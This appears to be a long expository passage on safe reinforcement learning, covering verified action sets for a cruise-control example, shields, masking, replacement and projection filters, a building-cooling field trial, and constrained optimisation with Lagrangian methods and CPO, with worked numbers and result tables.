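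Suppose the follower gets a reward of 1 for arriving at equal speed with a gap between 5 and 10, and 0 otherwise. The table starts at zero, each update moves an entry halfway to its new value, and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, the entry for closing at a gap of 10 stays at zero, because the step gives no reward and the entries for the next state are still zero. The entry for opening at a gap of 7 rises to 0.5. The entry for closing at a gap of 10 rises only on a second trip along the same route, to 0.225. The reward spreads back through the table one step per trip, so a learner like this needs many trips.

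### Why the theorem covers every learner

The theorem guarantees that every state the learner reaches is safe if two premises hold. The first is that the safety claim init → [(ctrl; plant)*]safe is valid, where init is the starting condition, ctrl the controller and plant the physics. The second is that the environment is accurately modelled, meaning that after any action the verified controller permits, the real next state is one the model allows.

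The argument is by induction over the steps of the trip, using the loop invariant from the safety proof. The invariant holds at the start. Suppose it holds in the current state. The learner's action has passed the controller monitor, so the verified controller could have taken it too. The model describes the environment accurately, so it allows the state that follows that action. Every step the model allows preserves the invariant, so the invariant also holds in the next state. Since the invariant implies safety, the system is safe throughout the trip.

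The argument depends only on the learner picking from the list it is given, not on the Q-table. Fulton and Platzer can therefore state the theorem for a generic learning algorithm, and it applies to a deep neural network, a learner on its first step, or one rewarded for crashing. The theorem also covers the training period, an advantage over verifying a finished policy, which comes too late to prevent damage done while learning.

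The list of permitted actions must not be empty, however. In the formal version of the algorithm, the process ends when no permitted action remains, but a moving car can't stop making decisions. The cruise control always has a permitted action, because opening the gap is always allowed. Kabra and colleagues' definition of a correct envelope requires at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

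### No crashes, and very little good driving

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated version of the cruise control with a finite grid of states. They trained one Q-learner inside the verified set and another without restriction, then ran each policy from 12,848 starting states where the hardest braking could prevent a crash. A run counted as falling behind if the follower lost track of the car ahead, and as steady if it neither crashed nor fell behind.

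| Training steps | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | restricted | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | restricted | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | ordinary | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The restricted learner never crashed, as the theorem guarantees. Ordinary Q-learning still crashed from 82 per cent of the starting states after 100,000 steps. But the restricted learner drove well from only 473 states (3.7 per cent). From the rest, it ended up roughly where the useless controller that always opens the gap would have taken it.

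In Fulton and Platzer's own table, the restricted learner reached more steady states than the ordinary learner but fell behind more than five times as often. They describe the result more favourably in their text, where they write that the restricted learner met significantly fewer fall-behind states. The increase in the table is not surprising, since a run that can no longer crash has to end in some other way. It is fairer to compare only the runs without a crash. The ordinary learner drove well in 72 of its 2,356 such runs, or 3.1 per cent, against 3.7 per cent for the restricted learner. So the two learners were about equally bad at following a car, and the restriction mostly replaced crashing with falling behind.

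Learning most likely filled so little of the gap because there was so little training. With three actions, a table covering 12,848 states has 38,544 entries. If a training step is a single action, 100,000 steps give each entry fewer than three visits on average, and the small example above needed two trips to pass a reward back by one step. With a hundred times as much training, the number of steady runs rose from 289 to 473, so the learner was at least improving.

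Random exploration may also have led the learner away from the states that matter. With A = 4 and B = 2, a follower that chooses at random between opening and closing adds 1 to its relative velocity per period on average, so it drifts backwards. Steady following requires a relative velocity of exactly zero, and a beginner will rarely stay there for long. (The actual values of A and B in the experiment may have been different.)

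Two more things make the 3.7 per cent hard to interpret. Fulton and Platzer excluded starting states in which a crash was inevitable, but they don't mention excluding those in which falling behind was inevitable, such as a large gap that is already growing fast, so readers can't tell from the table how many steady runs a perfect driver would have achieved. The paper also doesn't specify the reward. If the reward was mainly a penalty for crashing, a learner that cannot crash would have had almost nothing to learn from.

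They call the experiments preliminary and chose Q-learning for its simplicity. I don't take the result as evidence that learning fails inside a verified set, but it clearly shows that the theorem does not establish whether learning succeeds there.

### Shields

A shield does the same job as the controller monitor, but an algorithm computes the shield from a finite model, whereas the monitor is derived from a hand-built proof. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues start with a specification in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". It requires the level to always be above 0 and below 100, and the valve to keep each new position for two further seconds after a change.

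The algorithm turns this into an automaton with six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and how recently it moved. A second automaton describes the water in one-litre steps, which gives 100 levels. Combining the two gives 600 states, plus one for violations of the specification and one for behaviour the model excludes. The algorithm then solves a safety game on these 602 states, with the environment choosing the flows.

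The shield accounts for how much the tank's level could change before the valve can be switched again. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and up to 6 litres could come in. When the level gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

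The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the learner a list of safe actions, as line 6 of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm does. If it acts after, it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The second arrangement also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list as input, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

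Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. "As little as possible" is relative to the model. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it. Alshiekh and colleagues also show that the shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges on such processes still converges with a shield in place.

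In one experiment, a simulated car learns to drive clockwise round a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. In each step it moves 3 pixels and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. It gets a reward for each step in the right direction and a penalty for each step in the wrong one, and a crash brings a penalty and a restart. The learner is a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network. The shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. This information is coarse, but it comes early enough because a car heading straight at a wall can turn parallel to it within 25 pixels.

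Computing the shield took 2 seconds. Over about 150 training episodes, the shielded car never crashed and its reward rose faster. The unshielded car also improved but was still crashing at the end. In the water tank experiment, both shielded and unshielded learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, which prevented violations without changing the learner's performance.

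These results are much better than the cruise control's, and the drone experiment by Koenighofer and colleagues suggests why. Averaged over five runs, the shielded drone learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time that the unshielded one needed, and it never collided. The unshielded drone eventually reached a similar reward. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the hard part of this task was avoiding the other drone. The shield took care of that, so the learner only had to find a route. The cruise control's shielding was just as complete, but its learner still had to match another car's speed exactly, and had to discover the right action separately for every state. A verified set helps a learner most when safety is the hard part of the task. Koenighofer and colleagues add that shielding can also slow learning, since visits to unsafe states sometimes teach an agent things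 it could use elsewhere.

### Cooling commercial buildings

Most of this evidence comes from small simulations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the better documented cases on real equipment. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building management company Trane let a learning system run the chiller plants at a university campus and a commercial building. They compared it with the existing rule-based controller, in part by alternating between the two each day. The learner used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial building.

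The system works much like line 6 of justified speculative control. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements and generates 100,000 candidate actions, each of which sets 12 values, such as target temperatures and which machines are on. It discards the candidates predicted to break a limit. It then usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally picks another to explore.

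The difference lies in how it decides what to discard. Limits on the actions themselves, such as the range of a target temperature, hold by construction, because the system only generates candidates within them. They do not settle what the plant will do in response. For that there are 24 further limits on measured quantities, and here the system relies on a set of neural networks trained on past data. It keeps a candidate only if

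predicted value + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit,

where α sets the degree of caution. If the networks predict a peak water temperature of 6.5 degrees with a disagreement of 0.3, and α is 2, the system counts the peak as 7.1 and rejects the action under a limit of 7. Were the networks all wrong in the same direction, the action would pass and the limit would be broken.

Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee hard limits on future measurements, so they designed the system to respect those limits if its predictions were correct, and made manual adjustments where necessary. Small violations were acceptable. The building's management system also ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. Apart from the ranges on the actions, none of the engineered safeguards described here comes with a proof that the limit will hold.

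Reinforcement learning was appealing for this job partly because it needs no detailed physical model of each building, which is expensive to develop and maintain. But a safety proof requires some model. The water tank example suggests that a rough model, with bounds on flows and temperatures, might have been enough to prove that some of the limits would hold, though a plant with several chillers is a much harder case than a tank with one valve.

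A later account, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), describes the learner as advising the existing controllers and returning control to them when it finds no safe action. The survey treats the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used earlier in Google's data centres, but the survey does not count that earlier system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that its controller did more than act on predictions.

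## How a learner is kept inside the verified set

A filter can remove unsafe actions before the learner picks one, as justified speculative control does, or correct the learner's pick afterwards. Either keeps the system safe if the proof is right, but the choice between them affects which actions the learner can try and what it can conclude from the results.

### Masking, replacement and projection

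Suppose the follower in the cruise control example is 1 unit behind the leader and moving at the same speed, with A = 4, B = 2 and periods of exactly one time unit. Closing for a period would use up the whole gap and leave the cars approaching each other at a speed of 2, so it is unsafe. Holding and opening are both safe. An untrained policy gives closing a probability of 0.5, holding 0.3 and opening 0.2.

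Krasowski and colleagues group methods for enforcing a verified set into masking, replacement and projection. In the formulas below, π(u | s) is the policy's probability of choosing action u in state s, and U_ver(s) is the verified set in that state.

Masking hides the unsafe actions and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one:

π_mask(u | s) = π(u | s) / (total probability of the actions in U_ver(s)) if u is in U_ver(s), and 0 otherwise.

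Replacement lets the learner propose any action and then applies the rule

executed action = u if u is in U_ver(s), and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ supplies a verified action. It can draw one at random or always use the same fallback, such as opening the gap.

Projection moves an unsafe proposal as little as possible:

executed action = the action in U_ver(s) at the smallest distance from u.

For the follower, the distance between two actions can be the difference between their relative accelerations, which are −2 for closing, 0 for holding and 4 for opening. Projection therefore replaces closing with holding.

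| | Close | Hold | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement by opening | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only masking keeps the policy's three-to-two preference for holding over opening. Random replacement makes the probabilities of the safe actions more equal, so the learner explores more. If the fallback is opening, the policy's least likely action becomes the one it takes most often, and the follower drifts backwards until the learner stops proposing to close.

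Masking needs the most computation, because the filter must check every action in each state the learner visits. A filter with a fixed fallback checks only the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback as the only feasible option when traffic is complex and time is short. Projection needs a sensible way to measure the distance between actions, and a list such as "turn left, sound the horn, stop" may not have one.

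### Choosing from a range of actions

The follower can now choose any relative acceleration from −2 to 4, and it starts at a gap of 0.625 with both cars at equal speed. After one period at −1, the gap is 0.125 and the cars are approaching at 1. The follower needs exactly that gap to recover, so the verified set runs from −1 to 4.

If the policy draws uniformly between −2 and 0, half of its proposals are below −1. Projection changes each of these to −1, so the follower executes −1 half the time. Random replacement swaps each of them for a uniform draw between −1 and 4, so four-fifths of the replacements open the gap. Masking cuts off the unsafe part of the distribution, which leaves a uniform draw between −1 and 0.

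Spending half the time at the boundary is a problem because, after a period at −1, the follower has no room to spare and its only safe acceleration in the next period is 4. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the verified set to a very small one. They suggest projecting unsafe proposals to a point some way inside the set, with a margin the learner can adjust.

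Engineers usually compute a projection from a control barrier function or by planning ahead. A filter that plans ahead, known as a model predictive safety filter, searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the learner's proposed action and leads to a set of states where the system can stay indefinitely. If the search fails, the filter can continue with the plan it found in the previous step. Krasowski and colleagues needed such a backup because small numerical errors sometimes made the search fail.

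Masking is harder with a range of actions than with a list. One version scales the whole range linearly to fit the verified set, which requires both to be boxes with the same centre. The follower's full range is centred on 1, so this mask could use only −1 to 3 and would rule out the hardest opening. When 4 is the only safe acceleration, the mask would leave the follower with no action.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, remove the restriction to boxes with three masks for convex sets. The ray mask pulls each proposal u towards the centre c of the verified set:

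executed action = c + (d_ver / d_all) × (u − c),

where d_ver and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of u, to the edge of the verified set and to the edge of the full range. For the follower, c is 1.5. The mask turns a proposal of −2 into −1 and leaves 3 unchanged, but it also turns −1 into about −0.29, although −1 was already safe.

The generator mask is for safe sets that are zonotopes, shapes formed by adding line segments together. The learner chooses a position along each segment, and every combination of positions gives an action inside the set. The distributional mask cuts off the unsafe part of the policy's distribution. Sampling from what remains takes a random walk of N³ steps for an action with N components, or 216 steps for six components.

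Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated tasks. With each of the three masks, the learner converged faster and reached a higher final reward than the same algorithm without a mask. They chose tasks for which they could compute a suitable set. On one task, a walking robot, the set expressed a limit on the power supply instead of a safety requirement.

### What the learner records

Return to the gap of 1 at equal speed. The learner proposes closing, and the filter opens the gap instead. One period later the gap is 3 and the cars are separating at 4. A learner stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and here it has two actions to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to store the step:

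- with the proposed action, as if closing had led to a gap of 3;
- with the proposed action and a penalty subtracted from the reward;
- with the executed action, so that opening led to a gap of 3;
- twice, once with the executed action and once with the proposed action and the penalty.

A record of the proposed action is accurate if the filter counts as part of the environment. At a gap of 1, the filter opens when the learner proposes closing, so the record correctly shows the gap widening after that proposal. In Oh and colleagues' formal definition of this environment, φ(s, u) is the action that the filter executes when the learner proposes u in state s. The next state has probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, u)), and the reward is R(s, φ(s, u)). The learner can train on such records without any information about the filter, and Oh and colleagues prove that a perfectly permissive filter does not lower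 the best achievable reward.

A learner that stores proposals without a penalty will give closing and opening the same value in this state, so it has no reason to stop proposing to close. A penalty breaks the tie in favour of opening.

The penalty can be a constant, or it can depend on the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract

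α × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

from the reward, where α sets the weight. With α = 1, a follower that proposes −2 and gets −1 loses 1 point, and one that proposes −1.1 loses 0.01. A constant penalty would treat the two proposals alike. Squared corrections worked best in their experiments. They add that the weight influences the final behaviour, and that nothing guarantees that the finished policy will propose only safe actions.

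### How the learning rule changes

Under masking, the Q-learning target may use only verified actions in the next state, so it becomes

R(s, u) + γ × (the largest Q(s′, u′) over actions u′ in U_ver(s′)).

Suppose closing is unsafe in the next state, where the entries are 10 for closing, 2 for holding and 1 for opening. If the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9, the ordinary target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the masked target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 because it leaves out closing. The 10 was set before training, and experience can't correct it because the learner never closes in that state. Without the mask, the error would spread to earlier states.

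Under replacement or projection, the learner can propose closing, observe the result and correct the entry. Krasowski and colleagues report that Gros and co-workers found Q-learning then needs no change, as long as the learner stores the actions it proposes.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They change the policy's parameters in the direction of

E[ ∇ log π(u | s) × A(s, u) ],

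where the advantage A(s, u) is how much better u turns out than the policy's average choice in s. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The expectation is over actions that the policy itself draws, so the method assumes that each action turns up in the data as often as the policy picks it.

Storing the executed action breaks this assumption. With opening as the fallback, the follower opens the gap 70 per cent of the time, although the policy selects opening only 20 per cent of the time. The results of opening therefore count three and a half times as much as they should. Closing never appears in the data, even though it is still the policy's most likely action. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own actions, should store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can store either action because they can also learn from actions chosen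 in other ways.

When a mask removes actions from a list, the learner's update should use the masked probabilities rather than the original ones. A neural network that chooses from a list usually gives each action a score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the learner holds and does well, following the gradient of the log of the original probability, 0.3, raises the score for holding but also lowers the score for closing, even though closing was unavailable and the outcome contains no information about it. Following the gradient of the log of the masked probability, 0.6, leaves the score for closing unchanged. For the distributional mask, Stolz and colleagues could not compute the corresponding correction to the gradient and treated it as zero. The ray mask needs no correction because its rescaling does not depend on the policy's parameters.

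### A comparison on two machines

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three mechanisms on two simulated tasks, keeping an inverted pendulum upright and hovering a quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could fly only in a vertical plane. All three mechanisms used the same verified set of states. The team ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 training steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

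No filtered learner violated the safety constraints. The table gives average rewards for finished quadrotor policies with four of the algorithms, where zero is the best possible reward. The percentages are intervention rates, the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an on-policy policy-gradient method, while twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are off-policy.

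| Mechanism and record | PPO, range of actions | PPO, list of actions | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Random replacement, proposed | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, executed | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
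| Projection, proposed | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.19 (49%) |

(The formula printed for the quadrotor's reward gives values between 0 and 1, so these figures are probably that reward minus one.)

The clearest pattern is that PPO did badly whenever it stored the executed action instead of the proposed one, and the filter then intervened in 68 to 86 per cent of steps. TD3 and SAC did about as well with either action. Both results are expected from the on-policy argument. The pendulum results fit the same pattern. Nearly every set-up scored between −0.06 and −0.15, but PPO with projection and executed actions scored −1.14 when choosing from a range and −0.52 when choosing from a list.

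Averaged over all five algorithms, random replacement scored higher than projection or masking, though not in every case. When PPO chose from a range and stored its proposals, projection scored −0.31 and random replacement −0.39. Projection also had much higher intervention rates, for example about 50 per cent against 5 per cent with SAC. Much of this is probably because projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the verified set, where the next proposal is more likely to be unsafe.

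Krasowski and colleagues found that, on average, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, but most of that benefit in the table comes from two cases, both with PPO. The other differences are at most 0.03. The penalty also helped in three of the four cases with a fixed fallback. For example, PPO with a list of actions improved from −0.34 to −0.19. This fits the tie between closing and opening, because with a fixed fallback an unsafe proposal has the same result as proposing the fallback.

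Masking had the best TD3 score, −0.16, but its score with PPO on a range of actions, −0.43, was close to the worst. The mask tested requires boxes with a common centre, so these scores are weak evidence about the more flexible masks that Stolz and colleagues developed later.

Other comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues cite don't yield a consistent ranking either. One on energy management found that a fixed fallback worked better than random replacement, and one on driving found that masking converged slightly faster than projection. They advise masking when the actions form a list, replacement with a penalty when they span a range, and projection mainly where a barrier function or a planning-based filter already exists.

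The comparison with the unfiltered learners is less reliable. Three of the four in the table violated the constraints about 95 per cent of the time, so they had not learned to hover. The fourth, PPO with a list of actions, had no violations and equalled the best filtered result. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers often make such comparisons unfair. Some tune only the safe method's settings or give it easier starting states. Others make the unfiltered learner continue after a crash, so it must learn to recover from situations no real machine survives. When Hamilton and colleagues removed these differences from earlier experiments, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

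### Adding the filter after training

If a policy is trained without a filter and one is added before deployment, the result is safe, but the policy then controls a filtered system that it was not trained on.

Consider, for example, a crude policy that always proposes to close the gap, with a filter whose fallback is to open it. From a gap of 6 at equal speed, the follower closes for two periods, to gaps of 5 and then 2. The filter overrides the next two proposals, which brings the gap to 0 and then back to 2. It accepts the two after that, which returns the cars to equal speed at a gap of 6, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The relative speed reaches 4 in both directions. The follower never breaks the rule that the gap must be at least zero, but passengers would not tolerate the ride.

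Control engineers call this chattering. In this example, projection would stop it, because at a gap of 0 and equal speed the safe action nearest to closing is holding. But a controller can still perform poorly with a filter that makes the smallest possible correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a PPO controller to make a small Crazyflie drone follow a path, without a filter or any penalty for breaking the constraints. When they flew the real drone with such a filter on, it followed the path poorly. A controller trained with the filter, with α = 1, flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

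Three changes to training help keep a learner inside the verified set. The filter corrects actions during training as well as afterwards, the learner receives a penalty for corrections, and training runs start only from states where the filter can find a safe plan. This last change rules out starts such as a gap of 199 with the cars approaching at 40. In simulation and on a real drone, the changes prevented violations during training, reduced the data needed, improved final performance and reduced chattering.

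*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a learner that chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart that balances a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

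### Taking the filter away

A learner that trains behind a filter may come to rely on it. If the filter always turns closing into opening, a policy that proposes closing earns the same reward as one that proposes opening, but the policy that proposes closing crashes once the filter is removed.

Hamilton and colleagues measured this with run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a safety filter. They trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, using PPO and SAC with ten random seeds per set-up. In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20. After training, they ran every agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without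 it.

One of their filters simulates a backup controller and switches to it when the learner's action would leave the backup no safe way out. With this filter and PPO, the share of successful runs changed as follows:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking, two dimensions | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
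| Docking, two dimensions | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking, three dimensions | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking, three dimensions | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Dependence was strong in two-dimensional docking and absent on the pendulum. It also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence but does not always cause it. The penalty reduced the risk but did not remove it.

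An agent can also depend on its filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. Another of their filters switches to the backup controller when the spacecraft is about to leave a predefined safe set. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with this filter but no penalty succeeded in 85 per cent of runs with the filter on and 83 per cent with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a safety constraint in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, while agents trained with both the filter and a penalty broke one in about 1 of 703 steps.

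Hamilton and colleagues' results on which action to record match those from the quadrotor benchmark. PPO agents that stored the executed action never docked in this set-up, with or without the filter. On the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum upright with the filter on, but lasted an average of only 65 of 200 steps with it off. SAC did well on the pendulum when it also stored the executed action. In two-dimensional docking with this filter, SAC hardly ever succeeded in any configuration, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute partly to reward values chosen with PPO in mind. Their finding that on-policy methods benefit more from a filter therefore rests on a rather uneven comparison.

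They rank training with an ordinary penalty for violations and no filter as the most effective method overall, and training with a filter and a penalty as the next best. They base this ranking on how agents perform without a filter, so it suits an engineer who plans to remove the filter after training. If the filter stays in place, an agent's dependence on it is harmless, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out. With the filter on, the order reverses in the two-dimensional docking results. Agents trained with the filter and a penalty docked in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent for agents trained with only the penalty for violations.

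## The view that safety should be part of what is learned

A filter needs a verified set of actions, and verifying that set requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety. For many systems, nobody has such a model. Krasowski and colleagues, who favour proofs, accept that provably safe methods do not apply where no safety model is available. A learner that receives a signal whenever harm occurs does not need a safety model, because it can try actions and learn to avoid those that tend to cause harm.

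Such a learner can also find hazards that no engineer listed. Suppose a warehouse robot records one unit of harm for each box it drops. The floor by the loading door is often wet, but nobody modeled this, so a proof that assumed dry concrete would allow a fast turn there. The robot will drop some boxes by the door and then learn to slow down. Someone still has to decide that dropped boxes count as harm and install a sensor to detect them.

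Krasowski and colleagues note that methods that make safety part of what is learned can be unsafe during training, especially early on. They see potential for these methods mainly where unsafe actions do no major damage.

The case for learned safety holds even with a perfect model, because some useful activities, such as driving among other people, carry a risk that nobody can remove. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and a rule that only sorts actions into safe and unsafe provides no way to make that decision.

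### A budget for expected harm

The standard formal version of this view is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to an MDP a cost function C, which scores harm as R scores success, and a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected discounted reward that an ordinary MDP maximises, and J_C(π) is the same sum for costs. A designer can add further cost functions, each with its own limit. If the model is known and has finitely many states, linear programming finds the best policy. Learning methods are for problems where the model is unknown or too large.

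Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A earns a reward of 10 and fails once in 1,000 runs, while route B earns 8 and never fails. If each failure carries a penalty of 1, route A's expected penalty is 0.001 per run.

| Rule | Robot's choice | Average pay | Failures in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.001 expected failures | A | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Budget of 0.0005 expected failures | A on half the runs, B on the rest | 9 | about 500 |
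| Penalty of 1,500 per failure | A | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Penalty of 2,500 per failure | B | 8 | 0 |
| Verified set | B | 8 | 0 |

If each failure carries a penalty of p, route A is worth 10 − p/1,000, so B is better only when p is above 2,000. The verified set excludes any route that could fail, so it would contain only B even if the reward for A were a million.

No fixed penalty reliably produces the mixture in the second row. With a penalty below 2,000 the robot always takes A, above 2,000 it always takes B, and at exactly 2,000 every mixture scores the same. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

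### A price that adjusts during training

Lagrangian methods let the algorithm find the penalty. They look for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier is a price per unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm sets

new λ = max { 0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d) },

where η controls the speed. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

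Suppose the robot's budget is 0.0005 and η is 1.6 million, so each update moves the price by 800. Starting from zero, the robot takes route A at prices of 0, 800 and 1,600. At 2,400 it switches to B, which is under budget, so the price drops to 1,600 and the robot returns to A. From then on it alternates between the two routes. Its average failure rate over this cycle equals the budget, but every second policy has twice the permitted failure rate.

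Real learners change more gradually than this robot, but they also oscillate, which makes them break the limit during training. In 2020, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* proposed a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary update adjusts the penalty using only the accumulated excess, while the new one also uses the present excess and its trend, so the penalty can start rising before the policy exceeds the limit.

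The example also assumed that the algorithm is given the failure rate. In practice it must estimate the rate from runs, and a batch of 1,000 runs on route A has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures. When that happens, the algorithm lowers the penalty for failure even though the policy fails more often than allowed.

These problems were still open in 2026. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) write that results depend crucially on the multiplier and that there is little empirical evidence on updating it automatically, although this is standard practice. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the OmniSafe software library, warns that a high initial multiplier or learning rate can lower the reward, while low values can lead to violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC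 Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation further with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, but the evidence comes from simulation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter, since a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

### Constrained policy optimisation, step by step

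Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay near the limit, not just the last one. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), doesn't wait for a price to catch up. At each update it works out the best small change to the policy whose predicted cost is still within budget:

1. Run the current policy and use the data to estimate how the reward and the cost change with the policy's parameters (the gradients g and b), and how far the cost is above or below the limit (c = J_C(π) − d).
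2. Find the parameter change Δ that makes g·Δ as large as possible while c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ. The matrix H measures how much a parameter change alters the policy's behaviour. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, in what researchers call a trust region, because the predictions are reliable only there.
3. If no change within the trust region satisfies the limit, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as fast as possible.
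4. Shorten the step if necessary until the sampled data confirm that it meets the conditions, then start again.

Step 2 also produces a multiplier, but the algorithm calculates it afresh at every update instead of adjusting an old one.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and each step can be at most 1 long. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 3 to the reward and does not change the cost. Raising the second by one unit adds 4 to the reward and 1 to the cost. The cost is now 24.6 and the limit is 25. Without the limit, the best step would be (0.6, 0.8), which gains 5 in reward but takes the predicted cost to 25.4. CPO instead takes (0.92, 0.4), which gains 4.35 and takes the predicted cost to exactly 25. If the cost were 27, no permitted step could reach 25, so CPO would take (0, −1), which lowers the predicted cost to 26 and the reward by 4.

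Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one such update can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it allows an excess of about 1,400. But if no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so in this case the bound excludes no policy. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update that the theorem covers.

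In five simulated tasks with a point-like robot, a four-legged one and a humanoid, CPO did better than the bound suggests and stayed close to the limit. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it at times during training. In one task, its four-legged robot kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, and then its violations grew faster than the penalty for them. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

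To leave a margin for errors, Achiam and colleagues also penalized the robot for the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as predicted by a model it learned during training. This penalty is a learned counterpart to the lookahead in a safety proof, and it almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors.

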